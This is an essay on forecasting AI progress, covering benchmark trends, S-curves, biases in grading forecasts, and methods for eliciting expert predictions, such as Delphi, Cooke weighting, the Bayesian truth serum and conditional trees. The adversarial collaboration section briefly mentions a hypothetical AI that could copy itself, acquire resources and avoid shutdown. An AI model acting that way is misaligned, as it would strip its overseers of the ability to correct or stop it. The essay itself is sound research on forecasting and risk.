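Good forecasters usually look up how often something has happened and then adjust a little for the case at hand. A post on Astral Codex Ten suggests that this may work worse for AI than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. If investment and computing power grow exponentially, the past will contain few examples of what is about to happen.

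*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes forecasts that were too slow to people's tendency to expect change to follow a straight line. This error grows sharply the further ahead they forecast. If the METR time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about 3.3-fold in the first year. Someone who expects the same absolute gain every year after that will forecast a 12-fold increase over five years, when the actual increase would be about 380-fold.

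Forecasts seem to get less accurate the further ahead they look. The AI Digest survey's one-year benchmark forecasts were mostly close, while LEAP's forecasts for 2030 were much poorer. In the Metaculus tournament, forecasts about two years ahead were no less accurate than those under a year ahead, but that range may be too narrow to show a decline. In the XPT, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended current trends, although most of those questions were not about AI.

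LEAP's forecasts of the METR time horizon fit less well. The experts' median matched a doubling every seven months, so they may well have allowed for exponential growth but assumed too slow a rate. Extending an exponential trend can also give dates that are too early. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil argued that human-level AI would follow once ordinary computers matched the brain's computing capacity. Sarma and colleagues report that algorithms, data and training methods have also mattered, separately from computing capacity.

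Forecasters have poor public data on how AI capability depends on computing power. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected records for 62 AI systems and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. None of the closed 2026 systems in the sample had a public compute estimate. Forecasters can therefore extend the capability trend but can't easily check whether growth in computing power drives it.

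### Straight lines and S-curves

Benchmark scores can't pass 100%, and they often follow an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Small gains near the bottom of the curve are easy to dismiss, as Todd did until late 2025. A rise from 2% to 4% is only two percentage points, but it doubles the score, just as a rise from 10% to 20% does, so the two gains are the same size on a logarithmic scale.

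If a score rises from 2% to 4%, a straight-line forecast adds two points at each further step. Repeated doubling gives much higher scores but soon passes 100%. An S-curve stays below 100% because it multiplies the odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), by the same factor at each step, in this case about 2.04.

| | Straight line | Doubling | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| After 2 more steps | 8% | 16% | 15% |
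| After 4 more steps | 12% | 64% | 42% |
| After 6 more steps | 16% | Impossible | 75% |

Scores on FrontierMath followed an S-curve more closely than a straight line. The best score rose from about 2% in November 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. If we extend those two points by nine months, a straight line gives about 66% and an S-curve about 87%. The actual score in September 2026 was 94%. However, many curves can fit two points, and most of LEAP's panelists answered before the end-of-2025 score was known.

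Coding forecasts were also too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median LEAP expert expected that in 2026 AI would solve 14% of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% soon after the survey closed.

A forecaster who expects progress to follow an S-curve still may not know when the steep part will begin or end. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the best language models went from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says this led many people to expect meaningful progress to take years. OpenAI's o3 then scored 76% that December, far above any smooth curve through the earlier scores. Some AI Digest respondents made the opposite error on SWE-bench Verified, expecting the steep part to carry the score to about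 90%. It fell short, and Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested had solved only 87% of the problems between them.

People also underestimated the METR time horizon and AI companies' revenue. These quantities have no upper limit, so misread S-curves can't explain the errors, and something else must have contributed.

### The old trend and the new one

AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, and to October on the METR time horizon, which grew 40% faster from then on. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the index's growth rose from about 8 points a year to 15, although the figures from before 2023 are very uncertain.

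Todd tends to forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. On Epoch AI's index, he would have expected a gain of 11.5 points a year, or 23 points over two years. Over the same two years, the faster trend would give 30 points and the slower one 16.

Choosing the midpoint may have been reasonable. If each trend was equally likely to continue, the midpoint had the lowest expected squared error, even though it would be wrong whichever trend continued. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected both this habit and his reading of benchmark curves, and that his forecasts were more accurate after that. We can't separate the effects of the two corrections.

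Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI progress had sped up by fitting curves to earlier results and checking how well they predicted later ones. Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. The best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Progress had not accelerated on the fourth measure, a machine learning test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, but that test had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

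The three measures that sped up mostly involve mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. If forecasters underestimated progress mainly because they missed the 2024 change, their forecasts should have been more accurate for tasks that are hard to check. Most forecasting surveys include too few questions about such tasks to test this.

A change in 2024 can't explain why forecasters missed Minerva's results in 2022. It also doesn't explain why Cotra and the AI Futures Project, who had allowed for faster growth, still underestimated progress in 2026.

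### Many misses or one

Errors about AI are related, since one better training method can raise scores in mathematics, coding and hacking at once. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, then 20 errors contain only about as much information as two independent ones:

20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9.

Some of the experts consulted for the Astral Codex Ten post suggest treating the underestimates from 2022 to 2026 as one large error, after which forecasts may return to normal. *The knowability of the future* gives some reason to take this seriously. It examined about a million settled prediction-market contracts in 12 subject areas and found that the market probabilities were highly calibrated. Crowds do not seem to underestimate change in general, so their errors about AI may be bad luck in one subject out of many, or AI may have some feature that makes their usual methods fail.

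The measurements are related too. In Costa's sample, 52 of 71 results came from METR's time horizon work and share tasks and methods, so they aren't 52 independent checks. METR has also revised its measure. For the seven systems scored on both versions, a doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A forecast made before such a revision could look too slow partly because the measure had changed.

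If a single shared surprise had caused the earlier misses, forecasters should also have adjusted once they had seen it. Forecasters in 2025 and 2026 knew about those misses, and most still expected too little. This points to a lasting bias or to several new surprises in a row. Forecasts about robots, medicine and other areas that depend less on the same training methods would be better evidence. If an investment slump made forecasts in all these areas too fast in the same year, that would suggest the earlier errors were also closely related.

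### Which forecasts people grade

Grading forecasts before their deadlines can make even perfect forecasts look too slow, and it distorted Alexander's 2023 count of the ESPAI tasks. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 breakthroughs a 50% chance of happening within ten years, with that chance spread evenly over the period. After two years, about ten will have happened, and none can have missed the ten-year deadline. If only the settled questions are graded, every event will have happened, though each was given a 50% chance.

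In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew their exact probabilities. Even this forecaster's probabilities seemed too low until every deadline had passed. The same bias appeared in forecasts on 2,018 settled Metaculus questions. Including the 35 questions whose deadlines fell after the data were collected raised the share of events that happened, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. Lehmann recommends leaving out every question whose deadline has not passed, even if its outcome is known.

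Counting only questions whose dates have passed would remove some of the most striking errors about AI, including LEAP's forecasts of FrontierMath for 2030 and of a Millennium Prize solution by 2040. Steinhardt's contest and the XPT's benchmark questions would stay. Forecasters underestimated AI on those too, so the pattern holds without the questions graded early, though including them makes it look stronger.

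People also choose which forecasts to repeat, as the conflicting scorecards of company leaders' predictions show. Scoring every question in a set chosen before anyone knows the answers avoids both problems.

### Use, economic effects and self-driving cars

Some forecasts of AI's use were too slow. People underestimated its use at work, and even AI 2027 expected the largest AI company to have annualised revenue of only $38 billion in September 2026, whereas Todd puts Anthropic's at about $65 billion that month. His own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies combined by the end of the year may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

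Forecasts for self-driving cars were clearly too fast. In September 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of Lyft, predicted that they would provide most of the company's rides within five years, and that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless ride service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. The capability therefore existed in one favourable place before Zimmer's first deadline, but almost none of Lyft's rides were driverless in 2021. By spring 2025 Waymo provided about 250,000 paid rides a week in a few cities, a small fraction of American ride-hailing, and private car ownership had not come close to ending.

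Self-driving cars took longer than forecast partly because they have to be so reliable. Suppose a car needs human help once every 1,000 miles, and that distance doubles every year. Reaching a million miles between interventions would take about ten years, even though the car would have impressed passengers from the start. A collision can't be undone, whereas a programmer can reject a bad answer from an AI and ask for another.

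Companies can also give millions of people a new chatbot on the day they release it, while a driverless taxi service needs vehicles, depots and permission to operate in each area. One serious accident can set the service back by years. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle hit her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

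Amodei's prediction about code and Hinton's about radiologists were also too fast, but programming has changed much faster than radiology or driving. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast that there would be no self-driving cars by 2026 was too slow.

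## How to ask experts for predictions that others do not share

Most of the surveys that underestimated AI progress reported a median, which hides what only a few people know. Suppose 100 researchers estimate the chance that AI will pass some test within two years. Three of them have used an unreleased model and say 80%, while the other 97 say 10%. The median is 10%, the same as if the three had not replied, and even the mean is 12%. But the results would look the same if the three were wrong. An organiser therefore has to find the unusual answers and then work out which are based on real knowledge.

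### Structured discussion

Experts can explain their unusual answers to each other. In Delphi, the procedure RAND used in 1964, they do so in writing and without names. IDEA, a later procedure from the University of Melbourne, adds a conversation. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each expert studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate and the chance that the range contains the true value.
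2. A facilitator shows everyone the answers under code names, asks for the reasons behind the highest and lowest, and checks that everyone has understood the question in the same way.
3. Each expert privately answers again.
4. The facilitator averages the second answers.

In 2018 Victoria Hemming and colleagues published a test in which 76 people, in eight groups, used IDEA to predict 14 future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individuals' answers, and discussion improved the answers further, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording. IDEA does not require participants to agree, so a dissenter's estimate remains separate until the last step, when averaging dilutes it. Anyone looking for rare views should therefore keep the individual answers and the reasons for them.

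In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, experts also begin with private judgments and a discussion. They then agree on one probability distribution, meant to describe what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them. This suits a company or regulator that needs a single answer, but it is less useful for finding unshared predictions because the final distribution doesn't show who disagreed. Few studies have compared SHELF's results with what later happened.

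### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that can give a lone expert most of the weight. He mixes the real questions with test questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. For each one, experts give a value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, another for 50% and another for 95%. The organisers then work out each expert's weight:

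weight = C × I if C is above a chosen cutoff, and 0 otherwise.

C measures calibration, as the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would by chance have a record at least as poor as the one being scored. I measures how informative the answers are, and is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. On ten test questions, a calibrated expert's 5–95% ranges should miss about one true value, and would miss four or more only about 1.3% of the time. An expert who missed four or more would therefore get little or no weight, regardless of reputation.

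Abigail Colson and Cooke checked the method in 2017 on 33 earlier studies. They used some of the test questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to score the results. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that multiplies calibration by informativeness. The gain came from ranges that were about twice as informative, though somewhat less well calibrated.

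This method is difficult to apply to AI. Someone at a leading lab may already know the answer to a test question about next month's benchmark scores, and would look well calibrated without having forecast anything. Good test results may also be little help in judging forecasts for 2036, since short-run accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was unrelated to participants' long-run beliefs.

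### Surprisingly popular answers

Another approach is to ask experts for their own answers and for predictions of how other experts will answer. Suppose 30% of researchers say yes to a question, but respondents expected, on average, that only 15% would. Yes is then "surprisingly popular". *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the surprisingly popular answer even when most people chose the other one.

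The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say "yes" because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that most people don't, so they expect to be outvoted. The average predicted share of "yes" votes is therefore very high. The actual share is lower, so the method selects "no". Weighting votes by confidence would not have helped, because the people who were wrong were about as confident as those who were right.

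Prelec and colleagues explain the rule with two possible worlds. In the real world, 60% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 90% would say so if it were true. People know both figures but not which world they live in, so they predict a share somewhere in between. The actual share is lower than they predict, which shows that Philadelphia is not the capital, even though a majority would say yes in either world.

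In tests on 490 questions with known answers, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. The most relevant test for AI forecasting used painting prices. Everyone knows that few paintings sell for more than $30,000, so each person starts from a low price, and a vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. The average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 painting above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. Forecasters who all start from the same slow historical trend in AI may underestimate progress in the same way.

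#### Future events

Nobody can know the outcome of a future event in the way that some respondents know Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tested the rule on sports and on the 2018 US midterm elections. They published their plans beforehand and also tested participants' knowledge of each subject. The table shows the percentage of outcomes predicted correctly. The last column gives the results for FiveThirtyEight, a website that used statistical models.

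| Events and forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9 | 51.4 | 62.0 |
| Same games, top scorers on the test | 59.0 | 60.2 | 62.0 |
| 110 election races, everyone | 79.1 | 80.0 | 86.4 |
| Same races, top scorers on the test | 79.6 | 82.7 | 86.4 |
| Same races, self-described experts | 77.3 | 71.8 | 86.4 |
| 465 basketball games, knowledgeable fans | 65.9 | 67.3 | 68.2 |

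The rule helped slightly when the respondents knew the subject, but the gains were so small that they could be due to chance. Among people who merely called themselves extremely knowledgeable, the rule did worse than a vote. FiveThirtyEight's models beat it every time, so an organiser with a good trend line should not replace that trend line with this kind of survey.

The rule also has a limit that matters for AI, because it only chooses between yes and no. Many interesting predictions have a probability of 10% to 40%, and calling them more likely than not would be a mistake. Two other methods use meta-predictions to adjust a probability or a number. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, used them to give hidden experts more weight, and did better than existing methods on 500 yes-or-no problems. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) gives a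 simpler formula for numerical forecasts:

adjusted forecast = 3f − 2g,

where f is the average of people's own forecasts and g is the average of their guesses about others' forecasts. If experts expect AI revenue of $300 billion on average, but think that others expect $250 billion, the adjusted forecast is $400 billion. The reasoning is that guesses about others rest mainly on what everyone knows, so the difference between f and g comes from private knowledge that a plain average would dilute. The formula can overshoot. With f at $50 billion and g at $100 billion, it gives a negative revenue.

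None of these methods can distinguish private knowledge from a private mistake. If more researchers believe a false rumour than their colleagues realise, the rumour will be surprisingly popular too. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that respondents with incomplete or misleading evidence may pick the wrong answer, and suggest asking what is more likely "given current evidence".

### The Bayesian truth serum

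Someone who wants yes to win could cheat by predicting that very few others will choose it. Prelec had already designed a scoring system in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum, that makes honesty pay. A respondent who chooses answer k receives

score = ln(xₖ ÷ yₖ) + α Σⱼ xⱼ ln(pⱼ ÷ xⱼ).

- xₖ is the share of all respondents who chose answer k.
- yₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. To get it, multiply the n predictions together and take the nth root.
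- pⱼ is this respondent's own prediction of the share who will choose answer j, and xⱼ is the actual share.
- Σⱼ means adding up the results for all the possible answers.
- α is a positive number that sets how much the prediction counts.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions and reaches its maximum, zero, when the prediction is exactly right.

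Suppose 30% say yes, everyone predicted that 15% would, and α is 1. The first part of the score is ln(0.30 ÷ 0.15) = 0.69 for a yes and ln(0.70 ÷ 0.85) = −0.19 for a no. Everyone loses 0.07 for the poor prediction, so those who said yes score 0.62 and those who said no score −0.27.

Answering honestly is the best strategy because a person's own opinion is some evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the answer is yes will usually expect more yes votes than someone who believes it is no. Each person should therefore think that the group underestimates how many people agree with her, which makes her real opinion the one most likely to be surprisingly common.

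*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which adapts the serum for training language models, restates two conditions under which the reward for honesty shrinks towards zero: everybody already knows how opinion divides, so no answer can be surprising, or people give the same answer for different reasons. Both conditions are common among AI experts. They read published surveys of their colleagues, and one may expect rapid progress because of an unreleased model while another expects it from extending a trend line.

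The serum also has practical problems, which *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes. The original version needs a large group and a fixed list of answers, and respondents can raise their scores by colluding. It also assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs, which existing data often contradict. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such mechanisms and concluded that nobody should adopt them yet for research, policy or business, because the evidence that they work is sparse and weak.

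In most tests of the serum, researchers did not explain it to respondents but just told them that they would earn the most by being truthful. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works fairly well regardless of the formula behind it. In one experiment, people donating real money gave 44% of their earnings to charity. People asked only what they would give said 77%, but those who also received the message about truthfulness said 47%. The message may be untrue, however, because honesty earns the most only if everyone else is honest too. In another study, the message worked only on women and on people new to such experiments, so it may not work on a panel of experienced male engineers.

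### Reciprocal scoring for distant questions

Organisers can't wait until 2050 to pay forecasters for accuracy. A forecaster who correctly predicts a catastrophe may also be unable to collect the reward, which makes predicting safety more profitable.

In 2021 Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, which uses other forecasters as a substitute for the outcome:

1. The organisers divide forecasters at random into groups that can't communicate with each other.
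2. Everyone forecasts, and the organisers compute each group's median.
3. They pay each group according to how close its median is to another group's.

If forecasters are rewarded for matching another group's forecasts and believe that group is trying to find the truth, their best strategy is to look for the truth themselves. Karger's team tested a variant of this method on 1,284 people recruited online, using ten forecasting tasks whose outcomes would be known. Some received flat pay, some were paid for accuracy, and some were told that they would earn most by matching a team of superforecasters. The last group was significantly more accurate than the people on flat pay and almost as accurate as those paid for accuracy. It also spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources as those paid for accuracy.

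Lehmann points out that these people probably trusted superforecasters more than themselves, so it made sense for them to aim for the truth. Two groups of equal skill might behave differently. In a further study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Their medians were similar, but nobody can observe what would have happened under policies that were not adopted, so the study shows only that the procedure can be carried out.

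A more basic flaw of reciprocal scoring is that it discourages experts from making predictions that others do not share. Lehmann illustrates this with a game in which two strangers label a picture and earn money if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should just write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. An engineer who has seen an unreleased model has the same reason to leave that knowledge out of her forecast. Reciprocal scoring is therefore better suited to finding out what a careful outsider would think about 2050 than what insiders know.

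Ordinary accuracy scoring still works when there is some chance of checking the answers. An organiser can ask forecasters to predict the results of ten AI experiments, pay for only one to be run and score everybody on that one. The forecasters don't know which it will be, so they have a reason to be honest about all ten.

### Conditional trees and adversarial collaboration

Two people who disagree about 2036 can also look for an earlier event that would change their minds. In a conditional tree, an expert starts with the distant question and names an earlier event that would greatly change their answer. The expert then gives the probability of that event, and the probability of the distant outcome with and without it. Each branch can lead to another, later event.

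Suppose two camps disagree about whether AI will do most office work by 2036, and an interviewer asks both about the same early sign.

| | Camp A | Camp B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the sign appears by 2028 | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of the 2036 outcome if it appears | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of the 2036 outcome if it doesn't | 40% | 5% |
| Overall chance of the 2036 outcome | 60% | 10% |

The last row is calculated from the others. For Camp A it is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%. The two camps now differ by 50 percentage points. If the sign appears, both raise their forecasts a lot but still differ by 50 points. If it doesn't, they differ by 35. An event can therefore change both camps' forecasts a lot without reducing their disagreement much.

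It is also possible to calculate how much a forecaster should expect to learn. If q is the chance of the sign, and a and b are the chances of the outcome with and without it, learning whether the sign appears should improve the forecaster's Brier score by an average of

q(1 − q)(a − b)².

This value is 0.04 for Camp A and 0.01 for Camp B. If Camp A gave the sign only a 2% chance and kept a and b the same, its value would fall to about 0.003. Experts asked for a warning sign often name something dramatic, but they learn very little by waiting for it if it almost certainly won't happen by the date.

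The Forecasting Research Institute published a test of conditional trees in August 2024. The institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions related to the risk of human extinction from AI. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts. By their estimates, the average new question with a 2030 date was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. This is good evidence that interviews produce better questions, although it rests on eight people's opinions about what would change their minds.

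In an adversarial collaboration, the two camps search for such questions together. The institute reported one in March 2024, with 22 participants. The half who were worried about AI gave a 20% chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. They argued at length, and neither side moved much. Among the best questions they found was whether evaluators would discover, before 2030, an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants estimated that learning the answer to one of the best questions would close only about one point of the 20-point gap. The groups were much closer on the chance of a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the worried group at 40%. So part of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about timing.

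### Two recent studies of AI experts

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, used meta-prediction in a survey about whether computers will have subjective experiences. They questioned 67 people in February and March 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. Participants gave their own probabilities and reasons, and also predicted the median answer of their professional group. Part of their pay depended on how accurately they predicted their peers' answers.

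The AI experts expected their group's median probability of digital minds by 2040 to be 32%, but it was 50%. The seven professional forecasters, whose median was 15%, expected 30%. Philosophers and other academics came within two points of their groups' medians. By the logic of surprisingly popular answers, the AI experts' result suggests private knowledge that a plain average would understate. But Caviola and Saad offer other explanations. People may hide such views from colleagues, or those who take the idea seriously may have been more willing to join the survey. If respondents were predicting the views of their whole profession, that selection would make high estimates look surprisingly popular.

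Caviola and Saad tested whether participants who understood their peers better also held different beliefs. They compared accuracy about peers with about 50 other answers and found no relationship that survived a correction for multiple comparisons. They add that a good score may only show that someone had guessed who else was taking part. Their last question asked participants to name any unusual views that might explain why their answers differed from others'. Several described assumptions that a probability alone would not have revealed, such as an expectation that very rapid progress would come either soon or not for a long time.

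In a newer study, researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries in three Delphi rounds in late 2025, according to a press release on GlobeNewswire (2026). The experts assessed 24 categories of AI risk over five years, a period the team chose as near enough for grounded judgments and far enough for new risks to develop. They judged each risk twice, once assuming that current trends continue and once assuming reasonable, cost-effective precautions. This separates disagreement about the danger from disagreement about how governments will respond. The team collected answers anonymously and published only combined results, which makes it easier for experts to be frank but prevents readers from finding an expert who expected something different and asking why.

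### An interview in five steps

Parts of these methods fit into a single interview of about an hour. The combination and order below are suggestions, and nobody has tested them as a whole.

| Step | Question to the expert | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open question | What do you expect within two, five or ten years that well-informed people outside your field do not? | Interviews have produced more informative questions; asking for surprises first is a suggestion |
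| 2. Own probability | How likely is it by that date? | Tested many times, with mixed accuracy on AI |
| 3. Others' answer | What would the median superforecaster, and the median colleague, say? | Works on factual questions; small and uncertain gains on future events |
| 4. Reason for the difference | What do you know or assume that they don't? | Exchanging reasons helped in IDEA; sorting the reasons by type is a suggestion |
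| 5. Early sign | What could happen within a year that would change your number, and to what? | Conditional trees produced informative questions; no test yet of whether the forecasts improve |

The interviewer starts with an open question, because a list of topics would direct the expert to what the interviewer already has in mind. Once the expert has named a development, the two of them turn it into an event with a date. The expert then gives a probability before guessing what others would give, so that the guess does not pull the answer towards the consensus.

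The interviewer should name the other group precisely and, where possible, ask it the same question. Suppose an engineer gives an event a 40% chance and thinks superforecasters would say 10%. If they say 12%, she understands their view and rejects it, and her reasons are worth hearing. If they say 35%, they nearly agree with her, and her opinion is less unusual than she thought.

An expert who makes a prediction that others do not share usually has one of four reasons. She may have evidence that others lack, such as results from an unreleased model. She may also weigh public evidence differently, interpret the event in the question differently, or just be more optimistic about technology. Private evidence deserves the most weight in forecasts for the next year or two and much less in forecasts for 2036. If the experts differ only on what the event means, the interviewer should reword the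 question and ask again.

The interviewer can also use the early sign to check whether the engineer's probabilities are consistent. If she gives the sign a 50% chance, and the event a 60% chance if the sign appears and a 10% chance if it doesn't, her overall probability for the event should be 35%, but she said 40%. A difference that small hardly matters. If the difference is larger, the interviewer should point it out and let her decide which number to change.

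### Anonymity, confidentiality and refusals

The people with the most useful private knowledge often can't discuss it freely. Most staff at AI companies have signed confidentiality agreements, and someone who reveals results that could affect a share price may break the law. An interviewer can still ask for a probability and the general type of reason for it, such as "I have seen evidence I can't describe", without asking for the underlying facts. That answer is useful even though outsiders can't check it.

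Confidentiality is usually better than anonymity for forecasts. In a confidential survey, the interviewer knows who gave each answer but promises not to tell. The interviewer can publish each person's answers under a lasting code name, so that readers can score that person over several years. In a fully anonymous survey, nobody can connect answers with names, so readers can learn that some expert was right but not whether the same expert is usually right. Code names protect people less well in small groups. Only seven professional forecasters took part in the digital minds survey, for instance, and a colleague might recognise one of them from a written explanation. To reduce this risk, the interviewer can paraphrase the explanations and let each participant approve the text.

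Refusals can change a result more than any scoring formula. Suppose an organiser invites 100 people from one lab, 40 answer, and 24 of those (60%) expect some event. The true share among all 100 could be anywhere from 24%, if everyone who declined would have said no, to 84%, if they would all have said yes. An organiser should publish how many people declined and where they worked. Asking the people who declined one short question, or asking participants how those colleagues would have answered, might narrow the range, but neither method has been tested on AI companies.

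### AI forecasting systems

An interviewer who needs an outsiders' answer to compare with the expert's can now get it from an AI system instead of assembling a panel. ForecastBench compares such systems with superforecasters on "dataset" questions, which ask how published figures such as share prices will change, and "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 extrapolation that AI would match superforecasters on this test around late 2026. Slightly sooner than that, by July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

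Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that a statistical adjustment has to make up for the gap in time. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute mentions the same weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Metaculus has run a more direct comparison. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

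An AI system that matches skilled forecasters may still have no information that the crowd lacks. On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026) checked 527 human and AI forecasters and found that, as of 11 August, none had reliably beaten that price, while 442 had done worse. An AI system is therefore a cheap and fairly good source for the consensus view, which the third step of the interview needs. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, already publishes experts' probabilities next to those of the public forecasting community and AI systems, along with the AI systems' reasons (*July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales*, 2026).

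De Neufville thinks AI systems' main advantage is thoroughness. In Telling the Future (2026) he describes an agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question, and estimates that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. He also finds that the systems are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that other forecasters make.

The questions in the interview go well beyond those in ForecastBench. The fifth step is to ask for conditional forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the institute tested them in about late 2025. Staff at the institute expect gradual improvement but thought in November 2026 that the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. Questions about causes are harder still. If an AI company's safety budget rises before an accident, the two may be related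 only because the company had already seen warning signs. The institute is studying such questions with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and observe what follows.

Like people, AI systems have underestimated AI progress, including on the Millennium Prize problems. Telling them to assume fast progress does not solve this. Staff at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that the systems then raise their estimates on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply.

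There is even less evidence about long horizons. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* pointed out in March that most of the questions settled so far had the shortest horizons. Sarma and colleagues consider it an open question whether the systems stay well calibrated on vaguer and more distant questions, such as when AGI will arrive. Researchers could find out sooner by removing all recent knowledge from an AI and asking it to forecast what happened next.

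## How to word a prediction so that it can be settled

Suppose an AI researcher tells an interviewer, "AI will soon do its own research." Nobody could score this. "Soon" might mean 2027 or 2040, and in a sense an AI already does research whenever it runs an experiment for an engineer. To turn the remark into a forecast, the two of them have to write down seven things:

1. the event, in words that leave little room for argument
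2. a threshold, which says how much of it has to happen
3. a date, written in full, because someone who reads the question years later may not know when "the next five years" began
4. a source that will decide, such as a government statistic or a company's published figures
5. a rule for what to do if that source disappears
6. any condition, such as "unless governments or companies deliberately slow development"
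7. a probability

Everything in a forecast except the probability belongs in the resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the forecast came true. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* also advise writers to imagine cases that barely qualify or barely miss, and to say how each would resolve.

Writers should also decide whether they are forecasting a source's behaviour or the facts it reports. According to Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, a question about when the World Health Organization will announce the end of a pandemic is about that organisation's behaviour, while a question about the hottest year is about the temperature, even if NASA supplies the figure.

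### The clairvoyance test

A question passes the clarity test if someone who knew every future fact could answer it without asking what you meant. Howard (1988) used that name in *Decision Analysis*, and forecasters now often call it the clairvoyance test.

Metaculus gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that even a clairvoyant would struggle to settle. The clairvoyant could watch everything the AI ever did and still not know which of its goals to count. "AI will soon do its own research" has the same problem, because the clairvoyant would have to ask whether research counts if a person chose the topic.

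Questions about what would have happened are harder to word so that they can be settled. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra uses "parity" for the moment when the leading AI company would suffer less from losing all its technical staff than from losing its AI agents. This is close to what many people mean by AI doing its own research. But no company is likely to try both losses, so even someone who knew everything that will happen might not know when parity arrived. A forecaster has to find a visible sign of parity or let somebody judge whether it has arrived.

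### What people mean by "probably"

A prediction needs a numerical probability even when the event is clearly defined. In March 1951, the CIA board that wrote the US government's main intelligence estimates called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a member of the board, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked him a few days later what odds this meant. Kent said about 65%, which startled the official, because he and his staff had read the phrase as much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

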